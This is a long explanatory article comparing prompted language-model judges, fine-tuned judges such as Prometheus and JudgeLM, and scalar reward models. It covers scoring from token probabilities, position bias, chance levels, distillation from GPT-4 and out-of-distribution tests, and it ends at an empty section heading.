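# Prompted language-model judges compared with fine-tuned judges and scalar reward models

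## Three ways to make a language model judge answers

An automatic judge is a program that reads a question and one or more answers to it, and returns a score or a choice. Language models, the systems behind chat assistants, write far more than people can grade by hand, and much of what they write (an explanation, a travel post, advice on etiquette) has no single right wording that a simple program could check. Developers therefore use language models as judges, in three main ways. They can prompt a general-purpose model to judge answers without training it for the job, which makes it a *prompted judge*. They can train a model further on examples of judgments so that it writes similar ones, which makes it a *fine-tuned judge*. Or they can replace the model's output layer, which normally produces words, with one that produces a single number per answer, and train the model to give better answers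 higher numbers. This makes it a *scalar reward model*, which leaderboards often list as a classifier.

People use these judges to rank models, to choose among answers and to supply the reward in training. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare chatbots in place of human raters. To choose among answers, a model writes N answers to the same question and the judge picks the one to keep, which is called *best-of-N sampling*. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) used a trained judge to pick among the answers Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro gave to grade-school maths problems. This raised the share of problems solved from 73 to 93.4 per cent without changing Gemini. In training, the judge scores the answers of the model being trained, called the *policy*, and an algorithm uses those scores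 as the reward, adjusting the policy so that they rise.

A judge that is good at one of these jobs is not necessarily good at another. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges trained to reason before answering with judges trained to answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed test pairs, but in seven of eight matched settings the judges that answered at once produced the better creative-writing policy, as judged by a larger model. Benchmarks mostly report accuracy on fixed pairs, so their results are only indirect evidence of how useful a judge will be for training.

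### One question, two answers

JudgeLM, an early fine-tuned judge, was trained on questions like this one (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023): the Rosslyn Mountain Boys, a band, released two albums of their own; how many would they have produced if they had made two more? One model answered "4". Another wrote only "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". Older metrics, which measure overlap with a reference answer, score the fragment higher. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, gives 0.00 to the correct answer and 0.52 to the fragment.

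A prompted judge would receive something like this, a cut-down paraphrase of the default prompt that Zheng and colleagues used:

> Compare the two answers below. Consider how correct, relevant and helpful each one is, and ignore their order and length. Explain your choice briefly, then end with "A", "B", or "C" for a tie.
>
> Question: The Rosslyn Mountain Boys released two albums. How many would it be with two more?
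>
> Answer A: 4
>
> Answer B: Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced

The model then writes its verdict as ordinary text. For this pair, GPT-4 was prompted with a template that asked for scores. It scored the answers 10 and 1 and explained that one was accurate and the other incomplete. The criteria (the *rubric*) are in the prompt, so they can be changed without training. But each call costs money. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) put the price of GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's recent models, at about 12 dollars per 1,000 judgments even at a low reasoning setting, which becomes expensive when a training run needs millions.

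In *pairwise* judging the model is given both answers at once, while in *pointwise* judging it is given one answer and grades it alone, say from 1 to 10. Pairwise judging picks up small differences better, as Zheng and colleagues point out, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers require 45 pairwise comparisons but only ten pointwise grades. Either kind of prompt can also include a reference answer for comparison.

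### Reading the score from token probabilities

A written verdict doesn't show how strongly the model favored it. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and software then picks one, often the most likely. A developer can use the probabilities instead. Suppose the prompt asks for a single letter and the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to "A" and 0.03 to "B". An "A" picked at 0.55 would look the same, but 0.97 is a much firmer verdict. For single answers, Zhang and colleagues ask the model whether the answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the score.

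A judge's grades can also be averaged, weighting each grade by the probability the judge gives it. Suppose a judge puts 60 per cent on a grade of 8 for both answers, and the remaining 40 per cent on 9 for one and 7 for the other. The most likely grade gives a tie, but the averages are 8.4 and 7.6. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this on four judges and found the average more accurate than the most likely token in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, graded one answer at a time, the most likely grade produced ties on 35 per cent of pairs in RewardBench, a standard test set. Using the average gave the right answer in 69 per cent of those ties and raised overall accuracy from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent.

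The 120 comparisons include judges that explained themselves before grading and judges that did not. The Llama figures come from grades given without an explanation. When the model explained itself first, its probabilities tended to concentrate on one grade, so averaging over the grades helped less. Prompted judges that use the same model can therefore differ by several points, depending on the set-up. Some researchers ask the judge to state its own probability in the output, as Li and colleagues did with fourteen models. The model generates this number as text, so researchers need to measure whether it matches the judge's real error rate.

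### Training a model to write judgments

A fine-tuned judge starts from the same kind of model. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, describe the usual method, which is to collect examples that each contain an instruction, answers and an evaluation, choose a prompt template, and train the model to produce the evaluation from the rest. For the album question, the instruction is the question, the answers are "4" and the fragment, and the evaluation is the text GPT-4 wrote as a prompted judge, with its scores of 10 and 1 and its reasons.

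Training minimises the *next-token loss*, which is the ordinary objective for teaching a language model to imitate text:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the template filled in with the question and answers, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the judgment, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights $\theta$, assigns to the correct next token. If the model assigns probability 0.5 to the score "10" and 0.8 to the score "1", those two tokens add 0.69 and 0.22 to the loss, using natural logarithms. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. JudgeLM was trained on 100,000 examples.

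The sum gives every token equal weight, so in a judgment with two score tokens and eighty tokens of explanation, the model mostly learns to copy wording. Zhu and colleagues put the scores first so that users can save time by stopping the model before it explains them, but this also means the model produces its scores before it has written any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained one judge to output only "Yes" or "No" and another to check the solution step by step before answering.

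### Training a model to output a number

A scalar reward model writes nothing. It reads the question with one answer and returns a number $r$. Its training data are *preference pairs*, each a question with a *chosen* answer and a *rejected* one, and a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability that the chosen answer is better:

$$P = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c} + e^{r_r}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}, \qquad L = -\log P$$

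where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose that partway through training the model gives "4" a score of 1.2 and the fragment 0.3. The difference is 0.9, and $e^{-0.9}$ is about 0.41, so $P$ is 1/1.41, or about 0.71. The loss is $-\log 0.71$, about 0.34. Had the scores been the other way round, $P$ would be 0.29 and the loss 1.24. Equal scores give 0.69. Training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction, hardest on the pairs that the model has wrong.

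The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.3 give the same probability and loss as 1.2 and 0.3, and the amount added to both scores can vary from one question to the next. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the loss therefore carries information about which answer to a prompt should score higher, but not about whether either answer is good. A score of 1.2 means little by itself, and training does not make it comparable with a 1.2 on another question.

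A scalar reward model learns its criteria from preference pairs and stores them in its weights. It takes no rubric, so a developer who wants different criteria normally has to find new preference pairs. It also gives no explanation, so a missed error can be hard to spot. Zhang and colleagues describe a maths problem in which a man replaces his cable package with streaming services, two of which cost 10 dollars *each* before a discount. The solution under review did not account for the "each". A verifier that outputs only a number, trained on correct and incorrect solutions rather than on preference pairs, gave it 0.999 out of 1. Their fine-tuned judge, which worked through the arithmetic in writing, gave it 0.0015. This is a single hand-picked example, but it shows why people expect written reasoning to help on maths.

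### Position bias

Pairwise judges are prone to *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Pointwise scorers cannot have this bias. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare two answers about business etiquette in Japan in both orders, it chose whichever came first, each time explaining that this answer was more detailed and comprehensive. On pairs of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict after a swap in 65 per cent of cases. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in 23.8 per cent and mostly chose the first answer.

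Position bias has shrunk in the best models but persists in small ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the rate at which a judge picks the first answer is from one half. The difference is 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, which means Qwen picks one position about 69 per cent of the time. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that, in a panel of four open model families, swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of pairs.

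A judge that ignores content and picks the first position with probability $q$ reverses its verdict whenever it picks the same position in both orders. This happens with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is always at least one half. The Gemma judge in that panel reversed its verdict on 78.8 per cent of pairs, as a content-blind judge would with $q$ at about 0.88. A reversal rate under 50 per cent is harder to interpret, since mild position bias and indecision can both produce it.

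The common remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the answers swapped, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. Another is to average the probabilities from the two orderings. Zhu and colleagues instead addressed the bias in training by adding copies of their examples with the answers and scores swapped, so that an answer's position would not predict its score.

### What a guesser would score

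*Accuracy* is the share of test items on which the judge prefers the answer labelled as better. Whether an accuracy is good depends on the accuracy of random guessing, which varies with the scoring rule.

| Scoring rule | How the judge guesses | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, judged once | Coin toss | 50% |
| One pair, must be right in both orders | A fresh coin toss for each order | ½ × ½ = 25% |
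| One pair, must be right in both orders | Always picks the first position | 0% |
| One pair, must be right in both orders | Gives each answer a random but fixed score | 50% |
| One right answer among four | Picks at random | 25% |

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, score RewardBench on single pairs of answers, while *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses one right answer among four. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes requiring the right verdict in both orders of the answers as standard practice for pairwise judges. A judge that ignores the answers' content passes that test only if it picks the first position once and the second position once. If it picks the first position with probability $q$, it passes with probability $q(1-q)$, which peaks at 25 per cent when $q$ is one half.

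*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) applies a both-orders rule to hard correctness questions and treats 50 per cent as the level of random guessing. That is right for a judge whose preference never depends on the order, such as a scalar reward model, but a pairwise judge that guesses at random each time would score 25 per cent. (The rule also accepts one correct verdict plus one tie, so a judge guessing evenly among A, B and tie would score 33 per cent.) A prompted judge that scores 40 per cent may well be responding to the answers' content, while a scalar model with the same score is doing worse than chance. Ranking the two together penalises the prompted judge for inconsistency between orders, an error the scalar model cannot make.

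### Enough for chat, short on reasoning and safety?

Prompting is commonly said to be enough for judging how helpful a chat answer is, but to fall short of training on reasoning and safety. Early evidence supports each part of this claim. GPT-4 agreed with human raters on chat answers more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. It was much worse at judging maths. When asked for the total of a bookstore bill, GPT-4 correctly answered 280 dollars, but when judging two wrong answers to the same question, it endorsed 295 and gave a faulty calculation that reached the same total. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, it passed wrong maths answers in 14 of 20 cases, and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution. The claim about safety relies on RewardBench, which reported scores for chat, safety and reasoning and had trained reward models at the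 top.

Li and colleagues ran prompted judges and an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on the same pairs of answers. Each pair was judged once, so chance is 50 per cent throughout. On RewardBench, the scalar model scored 94.0 per cent and the prompted judge GPT-6 Astra scored 92.5. On JudgeBench, the harder test of reasoning, the scalar model scored 71.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1. Contrary to the old summary, then, at least one current prompted judge does better than this scalar model on reasoning.

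That result may not be due to prompting. The two judges differ in far more than method, and the most obvious other explanations are model size and the ability to reason at length before answering. In the same experiment, Qwen3-32B, prompted and with its reasoning switched off, scored 66.9 per cent on JudgeBench. The scalar model scored higher, though it builds on a Qwen3 model a quarter of that size, so the trained judge again did better when both judges came from the same model family. A fair test of the method would compare a model with its own fine-tuned version, but few experiments do this.

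The source of the labels can be just as misleading. According to Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 supplied both the training judgments and the test labels for JudgeLM and for Prometheus, another early fine-tuned judge. High accuracy on such a test means close agreement with GPT-4, even where GPT-4 is wrong. Auto-J, a judge from the same period, was trained and tested on human labels, so its accuracy and JudgeLM's measure different things.

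Overlap between training and test data also affects the comparison. A fine-tuned judge usually scores highest in-domain, on test items built the same way as its training examples, an advantage nobody deliberately gives a prompted judge. The overlap can also be accidental. The maths pairs in RewardBench come from PRM800k, a public dataset that many developers use to train reward models. Tan and colleagues suspect that this is why the strongest model scored 97 per cent on RewardBench's maths and code pairs, while the best reward model they tested on JudgeBench's newer problems scored 64 per cent.

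## Prometheus and JudgeLM: small models trained on GPT-4's judgments

In 2023 the standard automatic judge was a prompted GPT-4, which was expensive. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Prometheus* that grading four models in four sizes each on 1,000 questions could cost over 2,000 dollars, or about 12 cents a judgment. That is roughly ten times the price Li and colleagues give for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could also change the model behind its service at any time, so old scores might not be reproducible. Users also had to send every answer to an outside company for grading, which Zhu and colleagues considered a privacy risk.

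Open models, which anyone could run on their own machines, were poor substitutes for GPT-4 at the time. When Zhu and colleagues prompted Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on Meta's Llama, it failed to produce a usable pair of scores for 77 per cent of questions. Both groups therefore paid once for a large set of GPT-4 judgments and trained small open models to imitate them. This method, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", is called *distillation*. The 100,000 judgments for JudgeLM cost about 4,000 dollars.

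### Making the Prometheus training set

Prometheus grades one answer at a time, from 1 to 5, against a rubric that the user supplies. To learn this it needed examples with many different rubrics. GPT-4 wrote nearly all of them, in a process with four steps:

1. Kim and colleagues wrote 50 rubrics by hand.
2. They showed GPT-4 four of these at a time, asked it for a new one, and had it paraphrase the results. Ten rounds of this produced 1,000 rubrics.
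3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions that suited it, each with a reference answer worth a 5. (A rubric about whether a text is formal enough for one's boss suits an email but not a maths problem.)
4. For each of these 20,000 instructions, GPT-4 wrote five more answers, one for each score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score.

In the last step, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 a score, such as 2, and prompted it to write an answer that deserved that score, with as many sentences as the reference answer, and then to justify the score. This produced equal numbers of every score and answers of similar length, so the student model could not do well by guessing a common score or by rewarding long answers. But the labels are the scores GPT-4 was aiming for, which may not be the scores it would have given the finished answers.

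GPT-4's own grades were quite different from the intended scores. Kim and colleagues measured the agreement with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in line and 0 when they have no linear relation. On test answers made by the same process as the training answers, GPT-4's grades had a correlation of only 0.74 with the intended scores. The 13-billion-parameter Prometheus reached 0.86, but it had trained on intended scores and GPT-4 had not.

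### A rubric and its reference answer

A Prometheus rubric consists of a question and a description of each score. PrometheusEval's *Quick Start*, a guide to the software for running these judges, includes one about empathy. In paraphrase, it asks whether the model responds with empathy when a user is upset or in difficulty:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Misses the user's feelings, or answers insensitively |
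| 2 | Notices feelings now and then, but often shows too little empathy |
| 3 | Usually notices and tries to be kind, but can miss the point or stay shallow |
| 4 | Notices reliably and responds well, with occasional lapses in depth |
| 5 | Always notices, and shows a deep understanding of the user's situation |

In the guide's example, someone asks how to cope with a break-up. The answer to be graded recommends letting the feelings out, keeping a journal, having a quiet cup of tea and talking to friends or a professional. The reference answer gives much the same advice, including the tea. Most of the descriptions are about how often a model shows empathy, which is hard to judge from a single answer, so comparing it with the reference answer is useful.

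Kim and colleagues had a more general reason for including a reference answer. Without one, the judge has to work out what a good answer would be before it can grade. They tested this by training the 7B version (7 billion parameters) with parts of the data missing. On rubrics it had not seen before, the correlation between its scores and the intended ones fell from 0.85 to 0.63 without reference answers, to 0.67 without the written feedback, and to 0.75 without the rubrics. Someone has to supply the reference answers, however, and for two of the test sets Kim and colleagues got them from GPT-4.

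### Prometheus beside GPT-4

The best-known result for Prometheus is its correlation of 0.897 with human scores, against 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the cheaper GPT-3.5. Kim and colleagues measured this on 45 answers, each with its own rubric, and left out maths and coding questions. For a sample of that size, the usual 95 per cent interval around 0.897 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so the test is too small to show whether Prometheus or GPT-4 was the better judge. In 58.6 per cent of comparisons, the human raters preferred Prometheus's written feedback to GPT-4's. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mainly for being too general, and Prometheus's mainly for being too critical.

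Prometheus did less well on larger tests. On three sets of chat questions (Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and FLASK), its grades had a correlation of about 0.47 with GPT-4's, while GPT-4's grades had a correlation of between 0.83 and 0.95 with its own repeat grades. On FLASK, Prometheus also did worse than a Llama model that Kim and colleagues had trained on other FLASK data, with only 12 broad rubrics.

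One experiment compared all three kinds of judge on 221 pairs of answers that people had labelled for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Prompted GPT-4 chose the better answer 88.7 per cent of the time. Prometheus did so 79.2 per cent of the time, the stronger of two scalar reward models 76.0 per cent, and the Llama model from which Prometheus was fine-tuned 73.8 per cent. Fine-tuning added about five percentage points but left Prometheus well short of GPT-4. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to the scalar models, because Prometheus often gave both answers the same grade and they had it grade again until one answer won.

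### Prometheus 2: merging two judges

Prometheus could grade single answers but wasn't trained to compare two. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) built a judge that could do both. For the pairwise training, they reused the earlier data, which had five answers to each of 20,000 instructions. This gave them ten pairs per instruction, or 200,000 in total. They treated the answer with the higher intended score as the better one, so GPT-4 only had to write a comparison explaining why it was better.

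The obvious next step would be to train one model on both sets of data. Kim and colleagues instead trained two copies of the same base model, one on single answers and the other on pairs, and then combined the copies weight by weight. In its simplest form, *weight merging* is a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \alpha\,\theta_d + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_p$$

Here $\theta_d$ and $\theta_p$ are the weights of the pointwise and pairwise judges, and $\alpha$ sets the share of each. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a weight that is 0.20 in one copy and 0.40 in the other becomes 0.30. The merged model is the same size as either copy, so it takes no more compute to run. The released versions use a variant called DARE-Linear, which calculates how training changed each weight, cancels a random selection of the changes, and scales up the rest to compensate.

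Merging a pointwise judge with a pairwise judge worked better than training one model on both tasks. With Mistral 7B, a small open model, as the base, the merged model's average correlation with GPT-4 on three pointwise tests was just over 0.6, compared with 0.54 for a model trained on single answers alone and 0.49 for joint training. Averaging several models can help simply by cancelling out their individual errors, so Kim and colleagues also merged two pointwise judges, and two pairwise judges. Neither merger helped, which suggests that the gain came from combining the two kinds of judging. The researchers have no firm explanation of why this works.

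The full results cover four pointwise tests, reported as correlations with GPT-4's scores, followed by four pairwise tests, reported as percentage accuracy with ties excluded. The larger Prometheus 2 is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from the company that made Mistral 7B.

| Test | Labels from | Mixtral 8x7B, prompted | Prometheus 2 7B | Prometheus 2 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus, prompted |
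|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Bench | GPT-4 | 0.566 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.694 |
| MT Bench | GPT-4 | 0.551 | 0.548 | 0.665 | 0.717 |
| FLASK | GPT-4 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 0.659 | 0.736 |
| Feedback Bench | GPT-4 | 0.673 | 0.882 | 0.898 | 0.788 |
| HHH Alignment | People | 77.4 | 74.7 | 85.5 | 94.6 |
| MT Bench human judgments | People | 71.4 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 77.7 |
| Auto-J Eval | People | 73.5 | 75.1 | 80.0 | 82.9 |
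| Preference Bench | GPT-4 | 84.0 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 89.9 |

Prometheus 2 beat Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, only on Feedback Bench and Preference Bench, which come from the same process as its training data. On the other six tests, the prompted Opus was ahead, sometimes narrowly. The larger Prometheus 2 did well against UltraRM-13B, a scalar reward model of the period. The two were close on HHH Alignment, but UltraRM scored only 56.0 and 59.9 per cent on the next two tests, not far above chance.

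The table also shows that fine-tuning raised Mixtral's score by about eight points on HHH Alignment but by only half a point on the human judgments from MT Bench. Across the three human-labelled tests, training on pairs alone raised Mistral 7B's average accuracy from 64.1 to 72.6 per cent, but raised Mixtral's by only about one point, to 75.4. Merging then raised Mixtral's average to 79.2. The stronger model had less to learn from GPT-4's comparisons, though Kim and colleagues also trained it with a less computationally demanding method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, which may have limited its gain.

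Training also made the judges less flexible. Prometheus 2 can grade an answer from 1 to 5 or choose between two answers, but Kim and colleagues warn that it is unreliable for a ten-point scale, a checklist or a ranking of five answers, all of which GPT-4 could handle with a new prompt. Prometheus 2 also depends heavily on reference answers. On FLASK, removing them lowered the larger model's correlation with human scores from 0.555 to 0.411, while GPT-4's fell from 0.679 to 0.616.

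### JudgeLM

Zhu and colleagues took 105,000 questions from public collections, gathered answers from 11 open models, and picked two of them at random for each question. GPT-4 scored each pair twice, once with a reference answer and once without. They kept 5,000 questions for testing and used the rest to train three sizes of Vicuna, with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters.

Model size mattered more than the amount of data. The 33B judge trained on 3,500 examples agreed with GPT-4 on 85.4 per cent of the test pairs, while the 7B judge trained on all 100,000 agreed on 83.7 per cent.

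Zhu and colleagues also looked for three biases, and tested a remedy for each on a 7B judge with 3,500 examples:

- Position bias. Adding training examples with the answers swapped raised the share of verdicts that survived a swap from 73.5 to 78.9 per cent. Agreement with GPT-4 hardly changed.
- *Knowledge bias*, their name for errors that arise because the judge doesn't know the relevant facts. Training and testing with reference answers raised agreement from 75.9 to 80.2 per cent.
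- *Format bias*, which means that the judge works well only with the kind of prompt it trained on. A judge trained without reference answers got *worse* when it was given them, falling to 73.1 per cent. Removing the reference answer from a random selection of training examples fixed this, and the judge scored 76.9 per cent without reference answers and 80.4 with them.

Format bias is a drawback of fine-tuning. Extra information that should have made the task easier made the judge less accurate because the prompt no longer resembled its training data.

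JudgeLM's abstract reports agreement with GPT-4 above 90 per cent and a speed of 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight GPUs, but these figures belong to different judges. Only the 33B model passed 90 per cent, and only in one experiment (90.06). It agreed with GPT-4 on 89.0 to 89.3 per cent of pairs in the main results, and took 15 minutes to judge the 5,000 pairs. The 7B model took three minutes and agreed with GPT-4 on 81 to 84 per cent of pairs. It was that fast because it wrote its scores first and stopped there. When it also wrote its reasons, the same job took 50 minutes. Leaving out the reasons seems to have had little effect on agreement, since a 7B judge trained to explain itself before scoring agreed with GPT-4 about as often (75.5 per cent) as one that scored first (75.9 per cent).

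### Agreeing with the teacher

Someone who already trusts GPT-4's judgments on a certain kind of question can replace it with JudgeLM and know roughly how many verdicts will change. But the rate at which the two agree doesn't determine how often JudgeLM is right. Suppose GPT-4 picks the better answer in 80 per cent of pairs, and JudgeLM agrees with it in 90 per cent. JudgeLM is then right 70 per cent of the time if all the disagreements fall on pairs that GPT-4 got right, and 90 per cent of the time if they all fall on GPT-4's mistakes.

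Zhu and colleagues say that JudgeLM's 90 per cent agreement with GPT-4 surpasses human agreement, citing the 82 per cent agreement among human raters on MT-Bench. But those raters judged different questions and worked independently, whereas JudgeLM had the advantage of being trained on GPT-4's judgments.

Human labels are a better check. On a test set made for another early judge, PandaLM, JudgeLM-33B agreed with people 75.2 per cent of the time and GPT-4 66.5 per cent, so a model trained on GPT-4's judgments may judge better than GPT-4 does. However, Zhu and colleagues took GPT-4's figure from PandaLM's developers, and a different prompt might explain part of the gap. JudgeLM-33B also kept 91.4 per cent of its verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped, compared with 85.8 per cent for GPT-4. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that stable scores do not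 by themselves show that a judge agrees with people. For example, a judge that gave every answer a 3 would be perfectly stable.

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small judges on verdicts from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, about whether an answer met a given criterion. They treat these verdicts as a target to approximate rather than as the truth, which is more careful than earlier work. They also checked 600 of the verdicts by hand and agreed with 90.9 per cent, after weighting the criteria by importance. Most of the disagreements concerned qualities such as completeness and clarity, so a judge trained on GPT-4o's verdicts is probably more reliable on whether an answer followed its instructions than on how clear it is.

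### What such judges are built on now

Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral 7B are several generations old, so the scores above are mainly of historical interest. Many judges trained in 2026 start from Alibaba's Qwen models. Xie and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and their results suggest that distillation adds less when the base model is better. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's verdicts raised the 1.7B model's accuracy on their general test set from 51.8 to 90.2 per cent, but lowered the 8B model's from 88.8 to 84.6. The 8B model improved slightly on a separate set of science questions.

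According to *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), early judges learned to imitate a stronger model or human votes, while later ones add or substitute other methods, often reinforcement learning. In a common version called GRPO, the judge writes several judgments of the same item, and training makes those that earn an above-average reward more likely. The reward can depend only on reaching the right verdict, so the judge no longer has to copy a teacher's wording. The judge in *Retrieval-Enhanced Cultural Evaluation for Social Media Translation Training* (2026) started from Qwen3.5-27B, learned from annotations by Google's Gemini and then from human ones, and finished with GRPO, writing eight judgments per item.

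Small judges have improved a great deal. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge trained with a variant of GRPO averaged 76.1 per cent over two recent test sets. RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter judge built on an older Qwen model, averaged 76.9 per cent. The two judges differ in both base model and training, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement.

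## Four fine-tuned judges tested outside their training data

The fine-tuned judges of 2023 got their highest scores on test sets built the same way as their training data. Huang and colleagues ran four released judges (JudgeLM, Prometheus, PandaLM and Auto-J) on one another's test sets, alongside prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. PandaLM, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on GPT-3.5's labels to pick the better of two answers. Auto-J, with 13 billion, was trained on human labels both to compare answers and to grade them one at a time.

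Three of the test sets contain pairs of answers, and the scores are percentages. The Prometheus test contains single answers, and the scores are correlations.

| Judge | Trained on | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | Pairs | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM 7B | Pairs | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J 13B | Both | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
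| Prometheus 13B | Single answers | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
| Prometheus 13B, grading each answer separately | Single answers | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | – | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4, prompted | – | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

Prometheus had the largest drop. It beat GPT-4 on its own test but was right on only 24.6 per cent of JudgeLM's pairs, where random guessing among "A", "B" and a tie would score 33. It had learned to write one grade, but the new prompt required two. Its accuracy rose to 54.2 per cent when it graded each answer separately and the answer with the higher grade won. Ties on its five-point scale probably account for part of the remaining gap. The adapted prompts also left out the reference answer, which Prometheus relies on heavily.

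JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were trained on pairs, had the opposite problem, with correlations of only about 0.4 on single answers. Performance dropped much less on new data in a familiar format. On PandaLM's own test, JudgeLM nearly matched PandaLM and Auto-J beat it. Auto-J, the only one of the four trained on both formats, also beat GPT-3.5 on all three pairwise tests. Much of the drop in performance therefore seems to come from the change of format, and developers can prevent this drop by training on more than one format.

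GPT-4 led on all three pairwise tests, but the JudgeLM test uses GPT-4's own labels as the correct answers. Its score of 84.2 per cent there mostly measures how closely a later version of GPT-4 agrees with an earlier one. The PandaLM and Auto-J tests use human labels, and on those GPT-4 led the Auto-J judge by only three to four points. The gap was wider on MT-Bench conversations with a follow-up question, which none of the four fine-tuned judges had trained on. GPT-4 scored 66.9 per cent on these, and the fine-tuned judges scored between 48.7 and 55.2.

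### Wrong answers that look better

In ordinary test pairs, the better answer often looks better too, so a judge can do well by rewarding polish. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a test designed to detect this. It has 419 pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. The 100 pairs in its Natural set come from existing preference data, which the researchers filtered and corrected until every pair had an objectively better answer.

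The remaining 319 pairs are adversarial. For the largest group, called Neighbor, Zeng and colleagues matched each instruction with a similar one from the same dataset that asked for something else. The correct answer was a weak model's reply to the original instruction, and the wrong answer was a reply to the similar one, usually by a stronger model. If the instruction asks for a list of a city's museums, for example, the wrong answer might be an elegant description of one of them. For two smaller groups, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction (GPTInst) or an attractive but unhelpful answer (GPTOut). The researchers wrote the last group by hand.

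They then collected eight verdicts on each candidate pair from judges based on ChatGPT, and discarded the pair if most of the verdicts were right. The remaining pairs are ones that ChatGPT judges tend to get wrong, so a score below the chance level of 50 per cent is less surprising. The pairs do have right answers, because experts who had not built the test agreed with each other on 94 per cent of a sample.

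| Set | JudgeLM 7B | PandaLM 7B | Auto-J 13B | Prometheus 7B | Scalar reward model, human labels | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 62.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 70.0 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| Neighbor | 23.1 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 38.1 | 64.2 | 85.4 |
| GPTInst | 26.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 30.4 | 76.6 | 89.7 |
| GPTOut | 46.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 27.7 | 51.1 | 76.6 | 72.3 |
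| Manual | 28.3 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 75.0 | 83.7 |

Huang and colleagues tested the four fine-tuned judges and concluded that they are severely biased towards superficial quality. The bias is plain, but fine-tuning may not have caused it. Zeng and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Llama-2-70B and Falcon-180B, none of them trained as judges, barely reached chance on the adversarial pairs. The scalar reward model in the table, from AlpacaFarm, also did badly. Nobody tested the models the four judges were built from, so those models may have been just as biased before fine-tuning.

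GPT-4's scores with the plain prompt are identical in both studies, although the studies list different versions of GPT-4, so Huang and colleagues probably copied the scores from the other study. Huang and colleagues left out the prompts that worked better. Adding a few general rules, such as giving priority to whether the answer follows the instruction, raised GPT-4's score on Neighbor from 64.2 to 78.7 per cent. The score reached 85.4 per cent when GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria and reference answer before judging. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in addition to the rules gave a lower score (75.0 per cent) than the rules alone, because GPT-4's reasoning often focused on the superficial appeal of the more polished answer.

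### New criteria and new prompts

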